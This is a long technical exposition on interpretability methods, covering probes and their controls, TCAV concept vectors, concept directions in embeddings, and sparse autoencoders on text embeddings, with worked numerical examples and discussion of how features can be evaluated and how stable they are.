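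Later work adapts the controls to the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, on average by 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

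According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the vectors really encode the property. It still doesn't show that the model uses the property.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, connect a probe to the model's output. Their method, TCAV, can test whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognize zebras. The user runs photos of striped things and a set of random photos through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the unit vector perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

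The next step uses photos of zebras. Let a be the activation for one of them and h(a) the network's raw score for "zebra", computed from that layer onward. The sensitivity to stripes is the slope of h in the direction v:

S = ∇h(a) · v

Here ∇h(a) is the gradient, the list of h's slopes along each coordinate. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S is positive.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and three photos have the gradients (2, −1), (1, −1) and (0.5, 1). Their sensitivities are 0.4, −0.2 and 1.1. Two of the three are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.67. Like the label-free scores for embeddings, S does not depend on the choice of axes.

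Even a randomly chosen set of photos produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photos, and reject concepts whose average score doesn't differ significantly from 0.5. This removed a misleading result in which dots seemed important for zebras.

They also tested the method on networks whose behavior they could check. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. The team then showed 50 people pixel heat maps for two of the networks and asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more. The participants were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when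 they were wrong as when they were right.

TCAV showed that signs of moderate disease influenced the "mild" grade in a network that grades diabetic eye disease. This is consistent with the network often grading mild cases as moderate. A doctor who saw the result wanted to reduce the influence of those signs.

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews more than thirty related methods and describes their basic idea as disentangling concepts after training. Unlike the coordinates of a β-VAE, the directions these methods find match concepts that people chose. But users can test only the concepts they think of, so later methods learn directions without labels.

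### From predicting a concept to using it

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, s for how striped a picture is and g for how much grass it shows, and the zebra score equals g. A probe can recover s perfectly, although the score doesn't depend on it. TCAV detects this lack of dependence if it has the right direction for stripes, which is (1, 0). The gradient of the score is (0, 1), so the score's sensitivity to stripes is 0.

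If most of the striped photos were taken on grass, the classifier that separates them from random photos may use both coordinates and learn v = (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is then 0.8 for every picture, so TCAV indicates that the network depends on stripes even though it does not use them. TCAV can also miss a real dependence. If the zebra score is 4s − 3g, the network relies heavily on stripes, but the sensitivity is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0.

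Repeating the test with new random photos doesn't solve this problem, because the striped photos still show grass. It would help to compare them with photos of dotted things on grass, which a variant of TCAV allows. In a real example of a mixed direction, Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction learned from photos of CEOs. Pinstripes came first, probably because of the suits and ties.

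Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, change the concept itself. For pictures that lack the concept and for which the model doesn't give a certain output, they estimate the probability that adding the concept would produce that output. This avoids having to find a direction, but it requires a model of how the concepts influence each other and a way to generate pictures from them.

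A third option is to move a vector along a direction and observe the model's behavior. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, did this with the token embeddings of Gemma 3 models. They computed each direction without training a probe on human ratings, by taking the difference between the two words in each of ten pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", and averaging the results. The positions of 301 words along 28 such directions still correlated with survey ratings, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.7.

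They then shifted a word's embedding by 35% of its length, restored the original length, and asked the model about the word. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call winter kind. Across the 28 scales, the side effect on one scale of shifting a word along another was proportional to the cosine similarity between their directions. The model therefore uses these directions, but shifting a word along one of them also changes the model's answers about other concepts.

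When Kozlowski and colleagues transformed the embeddings to reduce the overlap by making correlated directions more independent, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. Some of the overlap may belong to the concepts themselves, since people also tend to rate beautiful things as kind.

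## Sparse features in two large text embedding models

The concept directions in the last section came from examples that people chose, such as photos of stripes or pairs of opposites. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from unlabeled embeddings, and people or language models name them afterwards. The β-VAE also learned from unlabeled data, but it had fewer coordinates than the image had pixels. An SAE has many more directions than the embedding has coordinates, and uses only a few of them for each text.

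### More concepts than coordinates

The embedding model gemini-embedding-2 turns a text into 3,072 numbers. People write about far more than 3,072 concepts, so the concepts can't all have their own coordinates, or even directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent them anyway by letting the directions overlap, which works because any one text involves only a few concepts. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu et al., 2024) explains that each concept is then spread over many coordinates, and each coordinate contributes to many concepts.

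For example, suppose an embedding has two coordinates, and tennis has the direction (1, 0), cooking (−0.5, 0.87) and law (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. A text only about tennis, with strength 2, has the embedding (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and replacing the negative numbers with zero gives the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. But a text that combines all three topics equally has the embedding (0, 0), the same as a text about none of them.

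The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that embeddings are sums of this kind, in which each direction stands for one concept and is multiplied by the concept's strength in the text.

### Inside a sparse autoencoder

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on gemini-embedding-2 and on llama-embed-nemotron-8b, whose embeddings have 4,096 coordinates. For an embedding x, their SAEs compute

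h = ReLU(W_enc (x − b))

z = h with all but its k largest entries set to 0

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset b, takes the dot product of the result with one row of W_enc per feature, and replaces negative values with zero. The second line is the sparsity rule, with k between 32 and 128 depending on the size of the SAE. The third line is the decoder, which rebuilds the embedding by adding the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its strength. These directions are the columns of W_dec and have length 1.

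Suppose an SAE uses the three topic directions in both its encoder and its decoder, with k = 1 and no offset. The embedding (1, 0.7) has dot products of 1, 0.11 and −1.11. ReLU sets the last to 0, the sparsity rule drops the 0.11, and the decoder returns (1, 0), giving a squared error of 0.49. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the average squared error over many texts, so if many tennis texts lie near (1, 0.7), the tennis direction turns toward them.

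Features that are never among the k largest would stop learning, so a second term in the loss trains these "dead" features to reconstruct what the others missed. Some SAEs penalize feature strengths instead of fixing k, but this can make the strengths systematically too low, according to O'Neill and colleagues.

The training loss doesn't take meaning into account, so the features have to be labelled after training. O'Neill and colleagues, who were among the first to train SAEs on text embeddings, used 425,000 abstracts of papers in astronomy and computer science. GPT-4o labelled each feature after reading the five abstracts in which the feature was strongest and some in which it was inactive. GPT-4o mini then predicted from the label whether the feature would be active in each of six abstracts. The median correlation between its predictions and the truth was 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science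 and 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy, depending on the SAE. Smaller SAEs scored higher, probably because their features were broader and easier to label.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that labels of this kind describe when a feature is active, not what it changes in the model. They set a feature's strength to zero inside a language model and measure the effect on the next token. The effect on a finished embedding is easier to compute, because removing a feature subtracts its direction multiplied by its strength. Roberts and colleagues did this to measure how much stripes contributed to the similarity of two garments.

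The meaning of the features also depends on which vectors the SAE learns from. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the activations of a Qwen model and checked 1,000 random features from each SAE for a stable meaning that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. When the SAE learned from single tokens, 17.2% of the features passed, compared with 34.8% when it learned from averages over whole passages. Text embeddings also represent whole passages, so they may be better training data for an SAE than single-token activations.

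### Three rays and a round cloud

The β-VAE could not reliably find the true factors because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle. Dictionary learning, the general name for what SAEs do, has the same problem if each embedding may use any number of directions. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026) points out that infinitely many sets of directions then fit the data. Limiting how many directions each embedding may use can remove this ambiguity.

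Suppose every text is about exactly one of the three topics, more or less strongly. The embeddings then lie on three rays that start at the origin. If we use the directions of these rays, we can describe each text with one number. If we turn all three directions by 20 degrees, the tennis text at (2, 0) becomes 2.27 times the first direction plus 0.79 times the third. We can still reproduce every point, but we need two numbers for each. With two perpendicular axes, we need two numbers for texts on at least two of the topics, however we rotate the axes. Allowing only one number per text therefore singles out the directions of the three rays.

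The rule has to be strict enough for the number of dimensions in the space. If a text could combine any two of the topics, the points would fill the plane instead of lying along rays. Two numbers per text would then be enough to describe the points using either the original directions or any rotated version of them.

Valentin and colleagues give a condition under which a vector has only one sparse description in a given set of directions:

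k < ½ (1 + 1/μ)

μ is the largest dot product, ignoring signs, between any two of the directions. In the plane μ is 0.5, so the condition allows one topic per text but not two. For 131,072 directions in 3,072 dimensions, μ can't be lower than about 0.018, so the condition can guarantee unique descriptions for at most 28 active features. Peng and colleagues use 128 at this size. Their SAEs' descriptions may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Valentin and colleagues themselves call μ a blunt instrument. Uniqueness in real embeddings therefore has to be tested empirically.

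### A postulate and what follows from it

Peng and colleagues turn the linear representation hypothesis into a postulate. For an embedding model f, there are M directions a₁, …, a_M and strengths z₁(x), …, z_M(x) such that

f(x) = z₁(x) a₁ + z₂(x) a₂ + … + z_M(x) a_M

for every text x. The strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any one text. In a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, the active features might include tennis, each of the players, England and a decisive victory. M can be much larger than the number of coordinates.

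The directions must also be far enough apart. If A is the matrix with the directions as its columns, there has to be a constant γ above zero such that

‖Av‖ ≥ γ ‖v‖

for every list of numbers v with at most 2K nonzero entries. The 2K is there because the difference between two descriptions with K features each can have up to 2K nonzero entries. The condition ensures that two different descriptions never produce the same embedding.

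Their first theorem compares this set of directions with any rival set that also describes every embedding exactly and keeps its directions far enough apart. The theorem has three parts:

- A rival can't manage with fewer than K active features per text.
- A rival with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K active features for some texts.
- A rival with the same M and K is the same set in a different order.

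The three rays are a small example with M = 3 and K = 1, where two axes use one fewer direction but need two numbers per text. Peng and colleagues call the features in the unique set atomic. To prove the second part, they link each atomic direction to the rival directions needed to rebuild it. If the rival set used fewer than 2K features per text, every group of atomic directions would be linked to at least as many rival directions. Each atomic direction could then be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival set would be at least as large as the atomic set.

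The theorem also requires every combination of K features to occur in the texts, with strengths in so many different proportions that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. For K of 2 or more, no finite collection of texts can satisfy this, because each text lies on a single line and finitely many lines would contain them all. Some combinations can't occur at all, such as those that include cats but not pets, since a text about cats is also about pets. The theorem is therefore an idealization even if the postulate is true. It also assumes that the atomic features exist. Peng and colleagues say so, and add that one could even see such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the linear representation hypothesis.

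Their second theorem, the recovery principle, connects the atomic features to SAEs that are too small to hold all of them. Let p_i be the share of texts in which atomic feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features less common than the m-th. An SAE with m features recovers feature i if

p_i ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. As the SAE grows, T(m) shrinks and more features pass the test, beginning with the most common. The theorem assumes that the SAE allows exactly K active features and that its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Every feature must also sometimes occur without any given other one, and the strengths must be well spread out.

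Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and has to describe the world in very few words. A single word for "tree by a sidewalk" saves space at first. But describing a lone tree then takes two words, "tree by a sidewalk" and "no sidewalk", so separate words for the tree and the sidewalk soon work better.

They derive three predictions:

1. Many features of a small SAE have matches in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
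2. SAEs trained on different data share the features that are common in both.
3. Large enough SAEs contain both broad features and the narrower ones that belong to them, such as "music" and "jazz".

For the third, they prove a separate version of the recovery principle for families of one parent and two children. This version guarantees that the features are active on the right texts, but not that their directions are unique.

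The theorems do not determine how many features should match, because nobody knows C. If the frequencies fell with the square of the rank, for example, the guaranteed number would grow only with the square root of the SAE's size. In principle, that number could still be zero at 131,072 features. The predictions are therefore about kinds of results, and no particular percentage of matching features would confirm or refute them.

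### Do features survive in larger SAEs?

The team trained SAEs of nine sizes for each model on about 90 million texts, mostly questions, answers and passages from Wikipedia and the web. To compare two SAEs, they linked every pair of directions whose cosine similarity was at least 0.7, then looked for the largest possible set of one-to-one matches. A feature counts as persistent if it has a match in every larger SAE.

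A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the team matched features to each larger SAE separately. A feature's matches in two larger SAEs could therefore be at right angles to each other. To avoid relying on directions alone, the team also compared the features' strengths across all the texts, again with a correlation threshold of 0.7.

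The table shows the persistent share at three sizes, and how many of the Gemini features had a match in an SAE of the same size trained from a different random seed.

| Features in the SAE | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched with another seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

About 70% of the features in the SAEs with 4,096 features persisted, meaning that they had matches in all five larger SAEs. By strength, the figures were 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. Raising k, the number of features allowed to be active, from 32 to 128 in the SAEs with 4,096 features lowered the persistent share to 59% for Gemini and 64% for Nemotron.

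The share is lower at 32,768 features, even though a feature there needs matches in only two larger SAEs. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that the number of persistent features will grow, not their share. For Gemini, the number rose from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881. In the SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 features, a random persistent feature was more common than a random non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time.

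Embeddings seem less orderly than the theory's ideal case. The team also trained SAEs, with the correct k, on artificial data generated from 4,096 known atomic features. About 94% to 96% of the features, measured by strength, persisted even at a stricter threshold of 0.8. The artificial data had far fewer features than real texts are likely to have, so the gap between the two results may reflect the difficulty of the task as well as a flaw in the postulate.

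### The same data, a different seed

Almost half the features in the 32,768-feature SAE had no match in an SAE that differed only in its random seed (last column of the table). This makes it hard to treat the features of any one SAE as a definitive list.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had already found this inside language models. Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on activations of the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,072 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Their definition of a shared feature is stricter, because the feature must have the same partner in both the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. The overlap fell as SAEs grew and rose with longer training. SAEs that penalize feature strengths were more stable than those with a fixed number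 k of active features.

Some of the features that don't reappear are meaningful. In one SAE, Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well when the feature was active. The closest match in the other SAE responded to groups of letters inside longer words. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features occurred in only one. They conclude that an SAE divides up the activation space in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

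Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at what distinguishes the features that reappear. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each feature of one SAE has a match in another. The average was about 0.75, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Unstable features were active at 0.18% of token positions, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their labels mentioned substrings more than three times as often. Removing unstable features hardly changed the reconstruction, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

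The unstable features also tended to lie in the same part of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the SAEs identify the same region but divide it into directions differently, much as one can choose different axes for a round cloud of points. But by their measure, this region still has about 60% as many dimensions as the full space, compared with 80% for the stable features.

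Different sets of features may be about equally good. Valentin and colleagues matched SAEs on six measures with a quite different algorithm, which alternates between finding the features' strengths and improving their directions. They take this as a sign that SAEs already find strong solutions, so better training alone may not make SAEs with different seeds learn the same features.

The recovery principle fits these results fairly well. It guarantees recovery of only the most common features, so rarer ones can differ from run to run without contradicting it. But Paulo and Belrose also found a significant number of frequently active features that other seeds did not share. The guarantee is also of limited use to someone who finds an interesting rare feature in a single SAE, because they can't tell from the theorem whether the feature is atomic. They have to train more SAEs to find out whether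 it even reappears.

### Different training data

To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections of texts: the full mixture, datasets built from Wikipedia, datasets built from other sources, and two random halves of the list of datasets. For each pair of collections, between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions had matches. For principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation at right angles to each other, at most 15% matched, and the median was 1%.

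Principal components are a weak baseline. When embeddings vary about equally in two directions, small changes in the data can rotate the components freely within the plane of those directions, as in the round cloud. Most of the thousands of components probably have at least one other component with nearly equal variance. The comparison still shows that similar data alone does not guarantee that two sets of directions will agree. But some of the overlap may come from shared texts, since eight of the ten pairs of collections had at least one dataset in common.

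Feature frequencies give stronger support. For pairs of collections that share no datasets, the team measured how common each feature was in the collection where it was rarer. In random comparisons between a feature with a match and one without, the matched feature was more common by this measure 84% to 93% of the time, as the recovery principle predicts.

Peng and colleagues also compared the two embedding models. The models' feature directions belong to different spaces, so features can be matched only by their activation strengths. Of the 131,072 features in each of the largest SAEs, about 11,000 (8%) matched at a correlation of 0.7, including features for trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and comments in source code. The team speculates that some atomic features may be the same for all models, but with only 8% of features matching, this remains a conjecture.

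### Features that split and come back

The third prediction conflicts with a well-known pattern. As SAEs grow, several narrower features often replace a broad one. O'Neill and colleagues call this feature splitting. They also found families of related features within a single SAE, each with one broad parent and several narrower children, so splitting does not always eliminate the parent.

Peng and colleagues explain splitting with texts about cats and dogs. Suppose a cat text has the embedding a_pet + a_cat, and a dog text has a_pet + a_dog. The best set of directions depends on how many the SAE can spare:

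| Directions available | What the SAE learns | Active on both cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| One | A mixture of pet, cat and dog | Yes |
| Two | Pet + cat, and pet + dog | None |
| Three | Pet, cat and dog separately | Pet |

With two directions, the SAE reproduces both kinds of text exactly, using one active feature for each text. Both directions are mixtures that include the pet direction, but no single feature is active on all pets. With three directions, each text needs two active features. An SAE that allows too few active features may therefore keep the mixtures even if it has enough features to learn the directions separately.

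The team found this pattern in Gemini's embeddings of single words. At each size, they chose the feature that best identified words beginning with "a". The table shows what share of the test words in each of four groups activated this feature.

| Features in the SAE | "ab…" | "ah…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

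At 2,048 features, separate features had taken over most of the words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". At 131,072, the SAE had a feature for each of these groups and one for all words beginning with "a". However, the team had also raised k from 32 to 128 between these sizes. When they used k = 128 at every size, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active features. This would help users, because k is easier to change than the size of the SAE.

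Mixtures also explain why some features have several meanings. In the Gemini SAE with 4,096 features, one feature responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest SAE had separate features for these. The team treats the largest SAE's features as stand-ins for atomic ones, so this result shows that the mixture can be split, but not that its parts can't be split further.

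They tested recovery more broadly on word beginnings, on cities with their countries and continents, and on more than 120,000 species classified from kingdom to genus. For each category, they picked the single feature and threshold that identified it best on half of the data, then scored them on the other half. The average score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 features at every level of all three hierarchies. No SAE could reliably identify a city's continent from its name alone, so they had to embed a question asking which continent the city was in. Even for basic facts, then, the features an SAE finds depend on what the embedding model was prompted to represent.

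The team also searched the largest Gemini SAE for pairs in which a broad feature is active in at least 70% of the texts that activate a narrower one. They found 114,762 pairs, some of which form chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns. An SAE of this size evidently keeps at least some broad features.

### Concepts that lie on curves

A single direction suits a concept that can be present to varying degrees, such as tennis. Days of the week repeat in a cycle, so a circle may describe their embeddings better. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for such concepts. The activations for days formed a loop, and those for colors formed a curved surface on which hue went around in a circle. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the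 shape matters to what the model computes.

A circle lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to describe it if their strengths can be negative. But in the five kinds of SAE that Bhalla and colleagues trained, each curve was spread over many more features than it has dimensions. Individual features covered short, overlapping stretches of a curve. Among the features for calendar years, some tracked the decade, while others were active for years with the same last digit.

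This offers another explanation for the differences between seeds. Suppose embeddings are spread evenly around a circle and an SAE covers it with four directions, 90 degrees apart. Each point is then a sum of two neighboring directions with positive strengths. Rotating all four directions by the same angle describes the circle just as well. Sparsity determined the directions when the data lay on three separate rays, but it can't do so when the data fill a circle evenly. Different runs will therefore divide the circle at different places, and each feature will look meaningful on its own.

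Peng and colleagues reply that atomic features can produce curves too. They embedded all 366 dates of the year with Gemini and selected twelve features related to months from the largest SAE. The strengths of these features, without their directions, reproduced the curved arrangement of the dates. Eight color features did the same for 374 colors. The team chose both sets of features by inspection.

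This shows that curves are compatible with the postulate, but Bhalla and colleagues would expect the same result, since they also find groups of local features that together trace a curve. Dates are a poor test of the two accounts because the name of the month appears in the text, so even features that merely divide a circle are likely to change where the month changes. Years and temperatures would be a better test because they have fewer natural boundaries. If SAEs trained with many different seeds divided them at the same values, that would be evidence for atomic features, whereas boundaries that moved between runs would be evidence for a curve. For such concepts, Bhalla and colleagues recommend interpreting groups of features instead of single ones, and they find the groups by checking which features tend to be active together or to exclude each other. They call this a workaround because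 features that respond to several things blur the groups.

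## Trained sparse features compared with random ones

Nobody knows which features a real language or embedding model uses, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE has found them. They rely on indirect measures, such as how well the SAE reproduces its inputs and how well people or language models can label its features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether an SAE has to learn meaningful features to do well on these measures.

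### Artificial data with known features

They first drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with varying strengths. They then trained SAEs with the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones, and counted a true feature as recovered if one of the SAE's directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

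The table covers two types of SAE. BatchTopK keeps the strongest entries across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU keeps every entry above a threshold learned for that feature. The fraction of variance explained is the R² of the reconstruction, so 1 is perfect.

| True features | SAE | Variance explained | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | BatchTopK or JumpReLU | 0.67 | 3 |
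| A few common, most rare | BatchTopK | 0.71 | 297 (9%) |
| A few common, most rare | JumpReLU | 0.71 | 225 (7%) |

Almost all the recovered features were among the most common ones, which fits the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues. The true directions, with the right strengths, would have reproduced every activation exactly. Training instead found a different set that explained about 70% of the variance, so a fairly good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the features behind the data.

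The artificial task is harder than the real one in one respect, because its features are crowded into 100 dimensions. If every active feature has a strength of 1, its dot product with the activation averages 1. About 40 inactive features would have dot products above 1, because random directions overlap. The same calculation gives about 5 such features for the SAEs the team trained on real activations, and less than one for the largest Gemini SAE in the last section.

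Crowding can't be the whole explanation, though, because a fourth type of SAE, TopK, recovered the features better on another artificial dataset, SynthSAEBench. The average cosine between a true feature and the closest learned one was 0.64 for TopK and 0.32 for BatchTopK, with 20 active features each. TopK keeps the k strongest features of each input, as Peng and colleagues did for text embeddings.

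### Three partly random SAEs

For the second test, the team trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. They compared them with three controls, trained on the same data:

| Control | What stays random | What training still changes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Decoder | The direction of every feature | The encoder, which determines when each feature is active and how strongly |
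| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point | The encoder, and the directions within that limit |
| Frozen Encoder | The encoder weights, so each feature responds to a random mixture of coordinates | The thresholds for being active, and the directions used for reconstruction |

They used three measures besides reconstruction. For interpretability, they tested how well automatically generated labels predict when features are active, much as O'Neill and colleagues did. For sparse probing, they tested how accurately the single most relevant feature detects a known concept, such as a person's profession. Both measures are accuracies, and random guessing would score 0.5.

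The third measure, causal editing, uses facts such as "Paris is in France". The tester replaces some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5.

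On interpretability, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90, and the best control, the Soft-Frozen Decoder, scored 0.87. The other results for SAEs with an average of 160 active features were:

| | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

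Korznikov and colleagues report that controls match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But each control score comes from whichever control did best on that measure, and no single control achieved all three. The Frozen Decoder's edits were only slightly better than doing nothing, and only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's features had interpretability scores above 0.7.

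The Soft-Frozen Decoder, which produced two of the three figures, is also much less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still turn enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any concept, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.3 with a concept, lowered the sparse probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. This is better evidence that scores on these measures depend on something other than precise directions.

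The team repeated the comparison in a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B. Trained SAEs and controls all had causal editing scores between 0.48 and 0.53 there. Since doing nothing scores 0.5, these results are little evidence of whether training matters.

### How random directions get sensible labels

GPT-4o mini described each feature based on up to 15 texts that activated it most strongly. A second copy of the model then predicted which of 100 new texts activated the feature. Half of them did, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

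Because the description comes after the feature, the feature doesn't have to match a concept chosen in advance. It only needs to be active on texts that have something in common, and the language model's activations for related texts are already close together. In the earlier example, tennis, cooking and law had directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Half of all random directions in that plane have a positive dot product with just one of the three topics. A labeller would correctly describe such a direction as "tennis", say, although nobody trained it.

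The scoring is also lenient because the texts that don't activate the feature are a random sample. A feature for tennis with the label "sports" would score well if few of those texts were about other sports. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates this kind of test as moderate evidence for a label. Stronger evidence would come from testing the label on near misses, such as texts about squash, and from checking that it doesn't fit other features equally well.

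*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. In many settings, SAEs trained on the activations of untrained Pythia models scored similarly on interpretability and reconstruction to SAEs trained on the activations of trained models. A readable label therefore doesn't show that the feature reflects anything the language model learned.

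Sparse probing benefits from having many features to choose from. Korznikov and colleagues argue that among tens of thousands, some will correlate with any concept by chance. The strength of these correlations depends on how the activations' variance is spread across dimensions. If activations varied equally in all 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given concept. If the activations and the random directions both lay within 50 of those dimensions, the best would reach about 0.55. The Frozen Decoder in the table draws its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so it favors the directions in which the activations vary most.

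Causal editing also involves selection, because the tester trains a mask to choose which features to transfer. Even a successful edit may change the output through a different mechanism from the one the model normally uses. In an example from the survey, a model's output is the sum of the second and third coordinates of an activation. Text A has the activation (2, 0, 1) and text B has (0, 0, 0), so their outputs are 1 and 0. Copying A's component along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) into B gives (1, 1, 0) and an output of 1. The edit reproduces A's output by changing the second coordinate, although the original difference in output came entirely from the third.

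### Empty features or weak tests?

These results could mean that the measures can't distinguish real features from arbitrary ones, or that SAEs find nothing real. The evidence supports the first explanation much better. Korznikov and colleagues write that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", but they call their findings a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

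Their own statistics show that training helps. Across both language models, trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The advantage was often small, and each comparison used only three random seeds.

Using the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin (2026) measured in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* how much such scores vary when an SAE is tested repeatedly. A difference between two single-run scores is reliable only if it is at least about 0.035 for sparse probing with one feature, or 0.016 for interpretability. A gap of 0.03 is therefore reliable for interpretability but not for sparse probing.

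Chanin also tested sparse probing on artificial data and found that SAEs that recovered more of the true features generally scored higher. However, scores reached a ceiling when probes used 16 features. Nearly every SAE then detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Training helps much more on a harder task. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, matched items across formal systems, such as the same mathematical problem written for two proof checkers. They compared items by their SAE features, giving rare features more weight, and scored each search as 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. For problems in Lean and HOL Light, the average score was 0.90 with trained features and 0.35 with a random dictionary of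 the same size and sparsity. The trained features scored highest on all the tasks, but without the extra weight for rare features they usually did worse than the original activations.

This is strong evidence that SAE training achieves something. It doesn't show that each feature corresponds to one true concept, because a match can depend on many features together. The random dictionary may also have been a weaker baseline than the controls of Korznikov and colleagues, which train about half of the SAE.

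### Known concepts and unknown ones

In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims about SAEs: that they recover known structure, that their labels predict when features are active, that the original model uses those features, and that the features help with a task. The survey's results on whether features help with a task depend heavily on whether the user already knows the concept.

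If labeled examples of a concept are available, a probe can learn the best direction for it from the original activations. An SAE feature, learned without those labels, has to come close to that direction. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on SAE features with probes on the original activations in difficult conditions, including scarce data, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE probes did worse than plain logistic regression.

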